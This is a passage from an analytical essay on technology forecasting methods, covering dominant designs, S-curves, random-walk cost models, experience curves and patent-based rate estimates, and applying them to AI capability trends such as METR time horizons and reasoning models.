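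The number of cycles also depends on the level at which the researcher analyzes the product. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs, technological innovations*, reviewed the empirical studies and found dominant designs at the level of whole products, components and the links between components. In cars, Abernathy dated the dominance of the internal combustion engine to 1902 and that of the V-8 engine to the 1930s. In 1920, car engines had therefore settled on a design at one level but not at the other. Some designs dominated only temporarily, in aircraft from 1933 to 1942 and in motorcycles from 1937 to 1949. Murmann and Frenken propose treating a product as a hierarchy in which each level can have its own cycle. They would look for the dominant design in the core components, which affect many of the product's functions and are therefore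 hard to change.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites evidence that a technology's performance improves by a roughly constant percentage each year over the long term. If most progress came during eras of ferment, the rate should instead rise after a breakthrough and fall once a design becomes dominant. However, the paper defines a technology by both its function and the body of knowledge it uses. A new paradigm may therefore count as a different technology with its own rate, so the evidence does not rule out a change of rate when engineers switch paradigms.

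### Finding breakthroughs in patent data

Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, tried to identify breakthroughs by calculation instead of historical judgement. They represented a technology as a network of patents linked by citations, and traced the main paths along which the most influential knowledge passes from older patents to newer ones. They then devised five scores to rank patents as likely breakthroughs. The best one was

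score = *P* × *c* / (1 + *b* + *c*)

where *P* measures how much of the patent's knowledge persists in later patents, *c* is the number of main paths that converge on it, and *b* is the number of earlier patents in the field that it cites. Including *b* stops a patent from scoring highly just because it cites a lot of earlier work.

To test the scores, Park and Magee simulated two separate patent networks over thirty years and joined them at one influential patent, which served as the artificial breakthrough. They ran the simulation 100 times for each of five network sizes, and the best score ranked the breakthrough among the top three patents in 96% to 99% of runs. They had partly expected this, because the score rewards the same features they had built into the breakthrough.

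Their second test used more than 33,000 real patents on magnetic storage. Three of these represent the giant magnetoresistance read head, a more sensitive sensor that hard-disk makers adopted in the late 1990s. The best score ranked them 2nd, 5th and 11th. A patent on air flow in a disc cabinet ranked 12th, so someone who did not know the history would still have needed an expert to identify the breakthrough.

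The score based on the cyclical model did worst. It gave high ranks to influential patents with only weak links to earlier influential ones, the pattern expected if a new paradigm had displaced an old one. It ranked one of the three patents 17th and missed the other two. In this field, at least, the breakthrough seems to have combined existing lines of work more than it broke with them. Park and Magee also doubt that anyone has reliably shown jumps in performance at breakthroughs, although they note that storage density began to grow faster in the mid-1990s. Their method is of little use for a current technology because it relies on citations from later patents, and these citations tend to peak three to five years after publication.

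### Applying the cycle to AI

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, in which people write down facts and rules for a program to reason with. Symbolic AI was a paradigm in Dosi's sense, and progress within it meant more rules and better search methods. Digital Equipment Corporation used one such program, XCON, from 1980 to configure customers' computer orders. It grew to thousands of rules, which became hard to maintain. The statistical methods that spread in the 1990s and 2000s learned from data but often needed people to choose which features of the data mattered, so they fall between symbolic AI and deep learning.

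In deep learning, a network with many layers learns the features itself. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, such a network left the correct label out of its top five guesses for about 15% of pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years, vision and speech researchers had largely abandoned hand-designed features. In Anderson and Tushman's terms, this breakthrough made existing skills obsolete. An era of ferment followed, in which researchers used convolutional networks for images, recurrent networks for text, and many variants of both.

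Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017). It processes all parts of a text in parallel and learns which parts are relevant to which others. The transformer looks like the dominant design that ended the ferment, at least for language. As in Anderson and Tushman's industries, the original version did not become the standard. The 2017 model had one half for reading a sentence and another for writing its translation, while most later large language models kept only the writing half. Unlike the dominant designs in those industries, the transformer did not clearly lag behind the best available performance, since the leading language models were transformers.

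Scaling up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, was a trajectory within this design. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that prediction error fell smoothly as model size, data and computation increased. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model a quarter the size of an earlier one on much more text, using about the same computation, and the smaller model did better. These improvements resemble Abernathy and Utterback's process innovation. But developers also kept adding new abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools, which is more typical of the fluid phase.

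OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, often ones with checkable answers, and the steps that led to correct answers become more likely.

### Are reasoning models a new paradigm?

There is a good case that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a new technological paradigm. Pretraining teaches a model to predict human text, whereas this kind of reinforcement learning trains it to find an answer that passes a check. Developers can also improve results by letting the model compute for longer while it answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning had raised one model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6%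 to 71%.

But DeepSeek had started from an ordinary pretrained transformer, and the training may have mainly made the model better at finding answers it could already reach. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025). The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given many attempts. In "ProRL" (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found that longer training on varied tasks did produce solutions the original model never reached, however many attempts it had. Both groups used fairly small models, so their results may not hold for the largest ones.

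The answer also depends on which level of Murmann and Frenken's hierarchy one considers. Reasoning models have the same basic architecture as earlier language models but are trained differently, so they are probably best classified as a new trajectory within the deep-learning paradigm. Because the training method builds on skills that laboratories already had, Anderson and Tushman would predict a short era of ferment.

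The classification affects which part of the past record a forecaster extends. METR's 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly about every four months from 2024. The table starts from GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and projects two years ahead.

| How the forecaster classifies reasoning models | Assumed doubling time | Horizon after two years |
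|---|---|---|
| Progress along the old trajectory | Seven months | About 25 hours |
| New trajectory with a temporary boost | Four months for one year, then seven | About 60 hours |
| New trajectory with a lasting faster rate | Four months | About 146 hours |

The boost may be temporary. Josh You of Epoch AI argued in "How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?" (2025) that laboratories could not keep increasing the computation for reinforcement learning so quickly for long. A laboratory that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount at most a hundredfold before it has to increase its total training computation.

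These rates come from the record of AI progress, not from the classification, and a forecaster who ignored paradigms could get the 146-hour figure by fitting only recent models. Knowing that the training method has changed is useful mainly at the start, when there are too few new models to distinguish a faster trend from luck. It also suggests that progress will be fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. METR found that no model designed a useful AI evaluation, which fits this expectation, though a single task is weak evidence.

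### Recognising a dominant design in time

Anderson and Tushman held that people can identify a dominant design only in retrospect. This follows from their definition, which requires four years of market share. If the current form of the transformer became dominant around 2020, an observer using their rule could not have confirmed this until 2024, the year o1 appeared. Time horizons that double every seven months grow more than a hundredfold in four years.

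Utterback is more optimistic and reports four signs that George White proposed in 1978 for recognising a dominant design early. Such a design removes a fundamental technical constraint without imposing a severe new one, makes improvements to other parts of the product more valuable, opens new markets, and builds on existing operations. By about 2020 the transformer would have met most of these criteria. It had removed the need to process text one word after another, which made recurrent networks slow to train. It made larger data sets and faster chips more valuable, had spread from translation to web search, and ran on chips that laboratories already used. Its one new constraint was that the computation needed to relate the parts of a text to each other grows with the square of the text's length.

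By 2016 an earlier design, the LSTM, also showed White's signs. This recurrent network had eased an old constraint by retaining information over long passages, it ran on the same chips, and it was part of the neural system that Google Translate had just adopted. A forecaster using the signs would probably have declared it the dominant design for language, yet most researchers replaced it with the transformer within a few years. Without a count of how often designs with these signs later failed, a forecaster cannot turn the signs into a probability.

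It is also hard to predict when a dominant design will lose its position. Murmann and Frenken cite Rebecca Henderson's 1995 study of the machines that print circuits on chips with light, in which the life-cycle concept failed as a forecasting tool. X-rays and electron beams were possible replacements for light, but unexpected improvements in components and related technologies kept the optical machines competitive. Forecasts that the transformer will soon be replaced could fail for the same reason.

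The best argument for using the cycle in real time is that imitation is visible early. Abernathy thought that a dominant design forces competitors to copy it or leave the market, and copying can be seen long before four years have passed. By February 2025, five months after o1, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all released reasoning models. Companies also copy fads, so these releases did not prove that the method would last, but they were a good reason to give reasoning models more weight in the trend while keeping some weight on the older record. A forecaster who averaged the doublings expected at the seven-month and four-month rates would have predicted a horizon of about 60 hours two years after GPT-5.

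## S-curves and the problem of the unknown ceiling

Engineers who keep improving a single design may eventually run out of improvements. On an S-curve, performance rises slowly while they learn to work with a new technology, faster as money and researchers arrive, and slowly again as they approach a limit. A forecaster who puts a technology in this class expects its present trend to end. The timing is hard to predict because it depends on a ceiling that nobody has reached yet.

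### The logistic formula

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve. If performance starts at *y*₀, its value at time *t* is

*y*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + ((*K* − *y*₀) / *y*₀) × e^(−*rt*))

where *K* is the ceiling and *r* the growth rate. The proportional growth at any moment is *r*(1 − *y*/*K*). Far below the ceiling this is almost exactly *r*, so the early part of the curve looks exponential. At the midpoint, or inflection point, performance has reached half the ceiling and the curve is at its steepest. After that, each year adds less than the year before.

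The table shows two logistic curves and a pure exponential that all start at 1 with a growth rate of 0.5.

| | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Time 8 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| Time 12 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| Midpoint reached at | 9.2 | 13.8 | Never |

The two ceilings differ tenfold, but at time 4 the curves differ by only 6%, which a measurement error of 10% would hide. If the error were a factor of two, about what METR reports for its time horizons, a single measurement could not distinguish the curves until about time 9.7. By then, the curve with the lower ceiling would have passed its midpoint.

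In practice the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate as well, and early on a slightly higher rate can make up for a much lower ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate of 0.515 stays within 1.5% of a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and a rate of 0.5 until time 4. By time 12, the first has reached 83 and the second 288. Curve-fitting software will still estimate a ceiling from the early data, but the estimate depends largely on small measurement errors.

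Ceilings are easier to forecast for adoption than for capability, which seldom has an upper bound known in advance. Adoption cannot exceed 100% of households for a technology like the telephone, though the true ceiling can turn out much lower, as it has for flying cars.

### Smooth curves and irregular steps

In "Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation" (2005), the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis traced the performance of 14 technologies in four markets and found that most did not follow a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for years, jumped, and then stayed flat again. A manager who mistook the first flat stretch for the top of the curve could have abandoned a technology shortly before its next jump.

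Sood, James and colleagues (2012) compared forecasting methods in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, using 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. They recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year, held back each technology's last five years of data, and forecast those years from the earlier data.

Their own model, Step And Wait, forecasts the size of the next improvement and the time until it arrives. Leaving out its adjustments for market conditions, the expected size of the next step is

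*M*(*c* + *S*) / (*Mn* + *a* − 1)

where *n* is the number of steps the technology has taken, *S* is their total size on a logarithmic scale, and *M*, *c* and *a* are constants estimated from the other technologies. For a brand-new technology, *n* and *S* are zero and the forecast depends entirely on the others. As steps accumulate, it approaches *S*/*n*, the technology's own average. A similar formula gives the waiting time. For incandescent lamps the model gives an average step of about 12% and an average wait of nearly 20 years. For magnetic storage it gives a step of about 42% every 15 months.

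Sood and colleagues ran most methods twice, the second time with added information such as a technology's year of introduction and its number of rivals. An error of 0.20 in the table means the forecast was typically wrong by about 22%, and an error of 0.45 means it was typically wrong by about 57%.

| Method | Assumed path | Median error | Median error with added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant percentage growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
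| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gompertz | Asymmetric S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Bass | S-curve borrowed from product adoption | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Step And Wait | Irregular steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | Not applicable |

The logistic curve clearly beat the exponential in the first comparison but did slightly worse than a forecast of no change. With the added information, the logistic and the exponential performed almost equally well. So in these markets, knowing that a technology was on an S-curve did very little to improve five-year forecasts.

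Information from other technologies helped more. All the curves in the table use data from the whole sample, and the forecasts were generally worse when Sood and colleagues fitted the curves to each technology separately. This is direct evidence that other technologies can help a forecaster improve on a technology's own trend. However, the gain came from pooling all 25 technologies without first sorting them into classes.

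Step And Wait was also the most accurate method in this test, or tied for most accurate, for ten of the 25 technologies. For five of those ten, its error was zero to two decimal places, probably because nothing had changed in the five years. Long periods without improvement are a safe assumption for arc lamps, but a five-year forecast of no change would be unreasonable for AI, where developers release better models every few months.

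The competition between two types of computer screen shows how flat periods can mislead. Liquid-crystal displays overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sony had kept investing in tubes, and by 2006 it needed a joint venture with Samsung to make liquid-crystal screens. An executive who drew one S-curve for each technology would have expected the curves to cross only once.

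### Ceilings that belonged to one firm or one component

Some researchers found real ceilings, but on something narrower than the technology as a whole. Singh and colleagues cite Clayton Christensen's 1992 work on disk drives, in which component performance flattened differently from firm to firm. Some manufacturers gave up on an older type of recording head when their progress with it slowed, while others kept improving the same type for years. A forecaster with data from only one of the firms that gave up would have mistaken that firm's difficulties for a limit of the technology.

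*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) examines the related claim that a technology's limits are predictable, using the case of the optical machines that print circuits on chips. After the paper appeared, the machines continued to remain in use longer than forecast. Chipmakers did not use their eventual successor, which relies on extreme ultraviolet light, for volume production until around 2019.

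Even a ceiling derived from physics may apply to only one design. A solar cell made from a single light-absorbing material can convert at most about a third of sunlight into electricity. Researchers have exceeded 45% by stacking several materials that each absorb a different part of the spectrum.

Chance can also produce a convincing plateau. Suppose a technology improves by 10% a year on average, with independent yearly variations that have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Average growth would be 5% or less in almost a quarter of five-year periods. Singh and colleagues similarly note that short stretches of a noisy exponential in real data can look like S-curves, but the pattern does not last.

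### Stacking several S-curves

If new designs keep replacing old ones, each may follow its own S-curve while the technology as a whole continues to improve. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied this idea to AI by adding logistic curves together:

*L*(*t*) = *a*₀ + Σ *aᵢ* / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *mᵢ*)/*wᵢ*))

Each wave *i* has a ceiling *aᵢ*, a midpoint *mᵢ* and a width *wᵢ*, the inverse of the growth rate. The formula was fitted to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023.

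| Wave | Midpoint | Systems the wave eventually adds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

Jin and colleagues concluded from this that the current wave was advancing fastest around 2024 and would level off between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers made a fundamental breakthrough. They also concluded that a technological singularity, in which AI drives its own development ever faster, was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

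The data cannot support such a precise forecast, because they end just before the estimated midpoint of the third wave, when the ceiling is still hard to estimate. The paper's own figures show that the estimated ceiling depends heavily on whether the data are split up before fitting. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves for systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between the two. In 2023 these three curves add up to about 768 systems, almost the same as the 771 on the curve for the total. But their ceilings add up to about 1,255, while the ceiling for the total is about 1,743, or 39% higher.

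The stacked curve fit the past much better than a single logistic or an exponential, but only marginally better than a log-periodic power law. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the stacked curve scored 168.6, the log-periodic power law 168.9, the single logistic 371 and the exponential 444. Physicists developed the log-periodic power law to describe financial bubbles. It can accelerate towards a critical date, so it implies a very different future from the stacked curve.

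It is too early to check the main forecast, because the fitted curve puts the yearly number of new systems at the end of 2026 less than 10% below its peak, a decline too small to notice in such a count. The same paper's curves for research papers can be checked sooner. Its curve for the yearly number of language-processing papers posted to the preprint server arXiv peaks in 2022 and falls to about half of that peak by 2026. That looks wrong, since in October 2025 arXiv's computer-science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and stopped accepting reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere. Its moderators partly blamed language models for making such papers easy to write.

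Neither count measures capability. Machine-written reviews increase the number of papers without improving any AI system, and a count of notable systems gives small and large advances the same weight. The forecast of a plateau by 2040 is therefore about how many systems and papers people will produce.

### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

METR concluded that its measure of AI capability, the time horizon, was growing exponentially, and that a logistic curve (an S-curve), if it applied at all, would reach its midpoint far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's midpoint is 6 June 2025, before the paper was published.

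Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measure errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Under their rule, estimating GPT-2's horizon at one minute when it is really about two seconds, thirty times too long, counts for less than missing a two-hour horizon by two minutes. The last few models therefore determine most of the curve. It fits those models closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but METR did not fit its curve to minimise that kind of error.

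Their second model explains why growth might have looked exponential. It divides capability into two components:

horizon = *g* × *B* × (1 + *c* × *R*)

*B* is the strength of the base model, which comes mainly from pretraining, and *R* is the strength of its reasoning training, which is zero for models without it. *B* and *R* each follow their own logistic curve over time, while *g* and *c* are constants. The components multiply because reasoning training greatly improves a good base model but does little for a weak one. In this account, base models improved quickly until larger training runs became too expensive, and reasoning training then kept the overall trend going.

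A theorem in the paper describes the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. With two components, growth starts at twice the rate of a single component, falls to about the single-component rate after the first midpoint, and nearly stops after the second. Proportional growth in this simplified version can only slow down, although METR's data suggest that it sped up around 2024. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because the model's reasoning term starts close to 1 and adds little until *R* becomes large. The theorem therefore supports the idea of an eventual plateau but does not explain the apparent speed-up.

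In the fitted model, base capability passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. Ge and colleagues were cautious about this result because they had only 15 models, used more parameters than METR, and tested the curves on the same data they had fitted. They also considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their main point was that anyone who extends the exponential is assuming that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep arriving.

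### Checking the two forecasts

The simple logistic curve failed almost immediately, because measured time horizons exceeded its ceiling. That ceiling is twice the curve's value at its midpoint in June 2025. METR measured horizons of about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 in April and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August, which puts the ceiling somewhere between three and four and a half hours. In January 2026 METR introduced a new set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was about 56% longer, so the equivalent ceiling is roughly five to seven hours. On the new tasks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the same month as the paper. In May it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

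These estimates are uncertain, and METR's range for one leading model went as low as 5 hours. One such result would be weak evidence against the curve. But on that curve, horizons would have almost stopped growing by early 2026, and successive models kept moving further above it.

The two-component model is harder to judge. It gave nearly the same forecast as METR's exponential for the first half of 2026, and both were too low. A seven-month doubling time, starting from GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks, would have given a horizon of a little over seven hours by March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview and measured more than twice that. The low forecast does not rule out the plateau that the model predicted for later in the year.

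The formula limits how high the plateau can be, because a logistic component can at most double after its midpoint. Reasoning reached its midpoint in June 2026 and the base model was already past its own, so the horizon could rise less than fourfold after that date. For several months nobody could test this properly, because METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. Its November update, which used longer tasks, still showed rapid gains on work that a computer can check. About four months after the two forecasts were due to diverge, there was therefore no sign of the plateau, although a gradual slowdown could take longer to show.

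METR's record since 2024, with horizons doubling about every four months, would have given a better forecast than any of these curves. The two-component model is still useful as a reminder that the trend has sources and that forecasters can ask how much further each can go. But it cannot be used to predict a third component, so whenever researchers were about to find one, the model would probably forecast a plateau too early.

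### Why percentage scores level off

Many of the S-curves in AI come from the way researchers measure progress, because percentage scores have to flatten near 100%.

METR's formula for the chance of success shows how this happens. A hypothetical test is made up entirely of eight-hour tasks, and each model in a series that takes it has twice the time horizon of the last. With the steepness *β* set to 1, a model with a horizon of *h* hours scores *h*/(*h* + 8).

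| Time horizon | Score on eight-hour tasks | Gain since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% | – |
| 2 hours | 20% | 9 points |
| 4 hours | 33% | 13 points |
| 8 hours | 50% | 17 points |
| 16 hours | 67% | 17 points |
| 32 hours | 80% | 13 points |
| 64 hours | 89% | 9 points |
| 128 hours | 94% | 5 points |

The scores follow a perfect logistic curve even though the horizon never stops doubling. The curve's midpoint shows only when the models became good enough for this test, and it would have come later on a harder test.

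Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose through nearly the whole S-curve in fourteen months. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best model had scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had now scored 97.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had since replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A far more capable successor could improve on the 97.6% by only about one problem, so a plot of the scores would level off in late 2026 even if models kept improving.

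ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows the distortion earlier in the curve. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% in spring 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro about 54% that December, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro about 77% in February 2026. Between the first two scores, the odds of solving a puzzle rose 38-fold, which added 51 percentage points. The same rise in odds from 77% would take the score to about 99%, a gain of only 22 points.

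A score can also level off below 100% if some of the questions are faulty. Epoch's corrections in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. If a tenth of the answers on a test are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 90%, and a logistic curve fitted to its predecessors' scores will show a ceiling at about that level. Correcting the answer key would raise the ceiling without any change in the models.

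## Steady exponential improvement and the differences in its speed

Measures without a ceiling, such as the cost of a solar panel, often improve by a roughly constant percentage every year. This pattern is called generalised Moore's law, after the prediction by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Each technology has its own rate, but forecasters usually work it out from the technology's own past, and a taxonomy that sorts technologies by speed then adds nothing to the trend. Records of other technologies can still show how far progress tends to stray from an exponential trend, and comparing the technologies' features may let a forecaster estimate a speed before there is much of a trend to extend.

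### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond treat cost as a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

*yₜ* = *yₜ₋₁* + *μ* + *nₜ*

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and *nₜ* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage makes this year's batteries 10% more expensive than expected, the forecaster starts from the higher price and applies the usual drift. The more common method is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and assume that next year's cost will be back near the line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

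The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds *K*² to the variance for each year ahead, or *τK*² over *τ* years. The forecaster also doesn't know the true drift. An estimate from *m* yearly changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and projecting it over *τ* years multiplies that by *τ*². The total error variance is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With ten yearly changes and a forecast five years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is 7.5*K*², so the standard deviation is about 2.7*K*. For a technology with *K* = 0.1, a typical error is around 30%. Uncertainty about the drift adds as much to this variance as new shocks do when the forecast horizon equals the length of the data, and more at longer horizons.

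In the hindcasts, squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. One reason is autocorrelation, the tendency of shocks in neighbouring years to resemble each other. Farmer and Lafond let each year's shock include a fraction *θ* of the previous year's surprise. They chose *θ* = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones. This correction raises the standard deviation in the example from 2.7*K* to about 3.6*K*. Their estimates of *θ* from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, so the higher value probably also makes up for other faults in the model.

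With this one adjustment, the formula fitted the growth of errors reasonably well across more than 6,000 hindcasts, at every horizon from one to twenty years. Forecasts also became more accurate as Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to their maximum of sixteen yearly changes. If technologies' rates of improvement often changed, older data would probably have made the forecasts less accurate. Beyond eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

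The choice of technologies makes these results look somewhat better than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar, whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would fail that test, so the hindcasts measure how well trends continue among technologies that went on to improve. More than half of the remaining 53 are chemicals. Nearly all the data are costs or prices, so the results are much better evidence about the cost of AI than about its capability.

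### Coal, nuclear power and solar modules

Rates of improvement can differ greatly among energy technologies. The price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years but had no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive after the first commercial plants opened in the 1950s. The price of solar modules fell from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation.

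Nuclear and solar power came into use within two years of each other, and someone in 1960 could have classed both as promising new energy sources. That classification would have been useless for forecasting their costs. Experts also forecast poorly, underestimating American nuclear costs by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a yearly change in log cost of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. Continuing that trend from 2013 gives a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030. They put the chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price at about 5%, compared with about 1% without the correction for autocorrelation. That correction, which draws on data from other technologies, does not change the median forecast.

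Technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. Across the 53 technologies, *K* is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so it is about 0.10 at a rate of 10% a year and about 0.40 at 50%. Before any correction for autocorrelation, a five-year forecast from ten yearly changes would typically miss by a factor of 1.3 for the slower technology and 3 for the faster one. A forecaster can still be about equally confident that the costs of both will fall, because the faster technology makes five times as much progress on the logarithmic scale.

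### Improvement with time or with experience

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Forecasts based on Wright's law depend on how many units have been made, whereas those based on Moore's law depend on how much time has passed. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two laws on 51 technologies.

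The laws give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. If log cost changes by *ω* for each unit of log cumulative production, and log cumulative production grows by *r* a year, then log cost changes by *ωr* a year. For solar modules *ω* was −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 23%. Cumulative production grew by about 37% a year, which makes *r* about 0.32. Multiplying the two gives a yearly change in log cost of −0.12, the same as the change measured directly.

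Cumulative production usually grows smoothly because each year's output is small compared with everything made before, so a boom or slump barely changes the total. Lafond and colleagues found that the errors of the two laws were highly correlated and that Wright's was only slightly more accurate. They also gave Wright's law the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have.

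The two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing at its old pace. Suppose the yearly output of solar modules had levelled off after decades of 37% growth. The next doubling of cumulative production would have taken about 2.7 years instead of 2.2, the one after that 5.4 years, and the next nearly 11. Under Wright's law, each 23% cost reduction would take correspondingly longer, while under Moore's law costs would keep falling at the same rate. The Second World War was close to an experiment, because governments suddenly ordered huge quantities of military equipment. Singh and colleagues cite a later study by Lafond and others, which found that experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

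The same ambiguity affects AI trends. Developers have used more computation almost every year, so capability that seems to rise steadily with time could equally be rising steadily with computation. Anyone who expects spending on AI to slow down therefore cannot forecast capability just by extending its past trend over time.

### Estimating speed from patents

Most technologies have no long record of performance, so Singh and colleagues estimated their rates of improvement from patents. American patents used to carry both American and international classification codes. Singh and colleagues defined a technology as the overlap between one American class and one international class. The overlap of two engine classes, for instance, contains about 20,000 patents on internal combustion engines. From about five million patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015, they obtained 1,757 technologies with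 at least 100 patents each.

They then measured how central each patent was in the network of citations, meaning how often it lay on a path connecting other patents. Because older patents and some fields collect more citations, they compared each patent with its position in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the network and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1. Thirty technologies with measured rates of improvement supplied the link between centrality and speed. Leaving out a statistical correction for working in logarithms, the fitted formula is

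yearly rate = e^(6.22*X* − 4.97)

where *X* is the technology's average centrality. A value of 0.3 gives about 4.5% a year, 0.5 gives 15% and 0.7 gives 54%. The idea behind the formula is that a technology improves quickly when it can draw on advances in many other fields.

Estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for network management software. The average is 19%, and more than four-fifths of the technologies improve by less than 25% a year. Only 201 improve faster than integrated circuits, whose rate is 36.5%. The twenty fastest all involve software, while candles, coat hangers and hammocks are among the slowest. The number of patents in a field explains only about 2% of the differences in speed.

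The evidence for the method is decent but limited. Earlier work on the thirty measured technologies found a correlation of 0.8 between a closely related measure of centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate, but the same thirty technologies supplied the formula's coefficients. They cover less than 15% of patents. The highest estimates are for software, where researchers have rarely measured long-term performance, so they are extrapolations into the field where the method has been tested least. Singh and colleagues note that their 1,757 rates have a similar distribution to Farmer and Lafond's 53, but the distributions could match even if many of the individual estimates were wrong.

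By a rough calculation, an estimate from patents is about as precise as one from five years of a technology's own cost data, so it is useful for a new technology but adds little for one with a long record. Suppose that the logarithms of the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.9, which is close to the spread of the estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is then a factor of 1.7, so an estimate of 20% a year corresponds to a range of roughly 12% to 34%. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, a technology that improves by 20% a year has a *K* of about 0.17. Five years of its cost data would give a range of about 10% to 30%, allowing for autocorrelation.

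These estimates are even less useful for AI. The patents end in 2015, two years before the transformer was introduced. Among the technologies that Singh and colleagues describe, the closest match to AI is a mixture of image analysis and digital watermarking, with an estimated improvement rate of 42% a year. Much of the later progress appeared in research papers and open code, or stayed secret inside companies, so adding newer patents would still give only a partial picture.

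### Why some technologies improve faster

In "Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement" (2011), James McNerney, Doyne Farmer, Sidney Redner and Jessika Trancik proposed that technologies improve slowly when their parts depend heavily on each other. In a simple version of their model, engineers who change any part must change *d* parts together. They try new parts at random and keep them only if they cost less in total than the old ones.

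As the technology gets cheaper, improvements become harder to find. Halving the cost makes the next success half as likely when *d* is 1, because only one part has to be unusually cheap. When *d* is 3 it makes success eight times less likely, because all three parts have to be cheap at once. Each success also saves less money. Together these effects make cost fall in proportion to

(number of attempts)^(−1/*d*)

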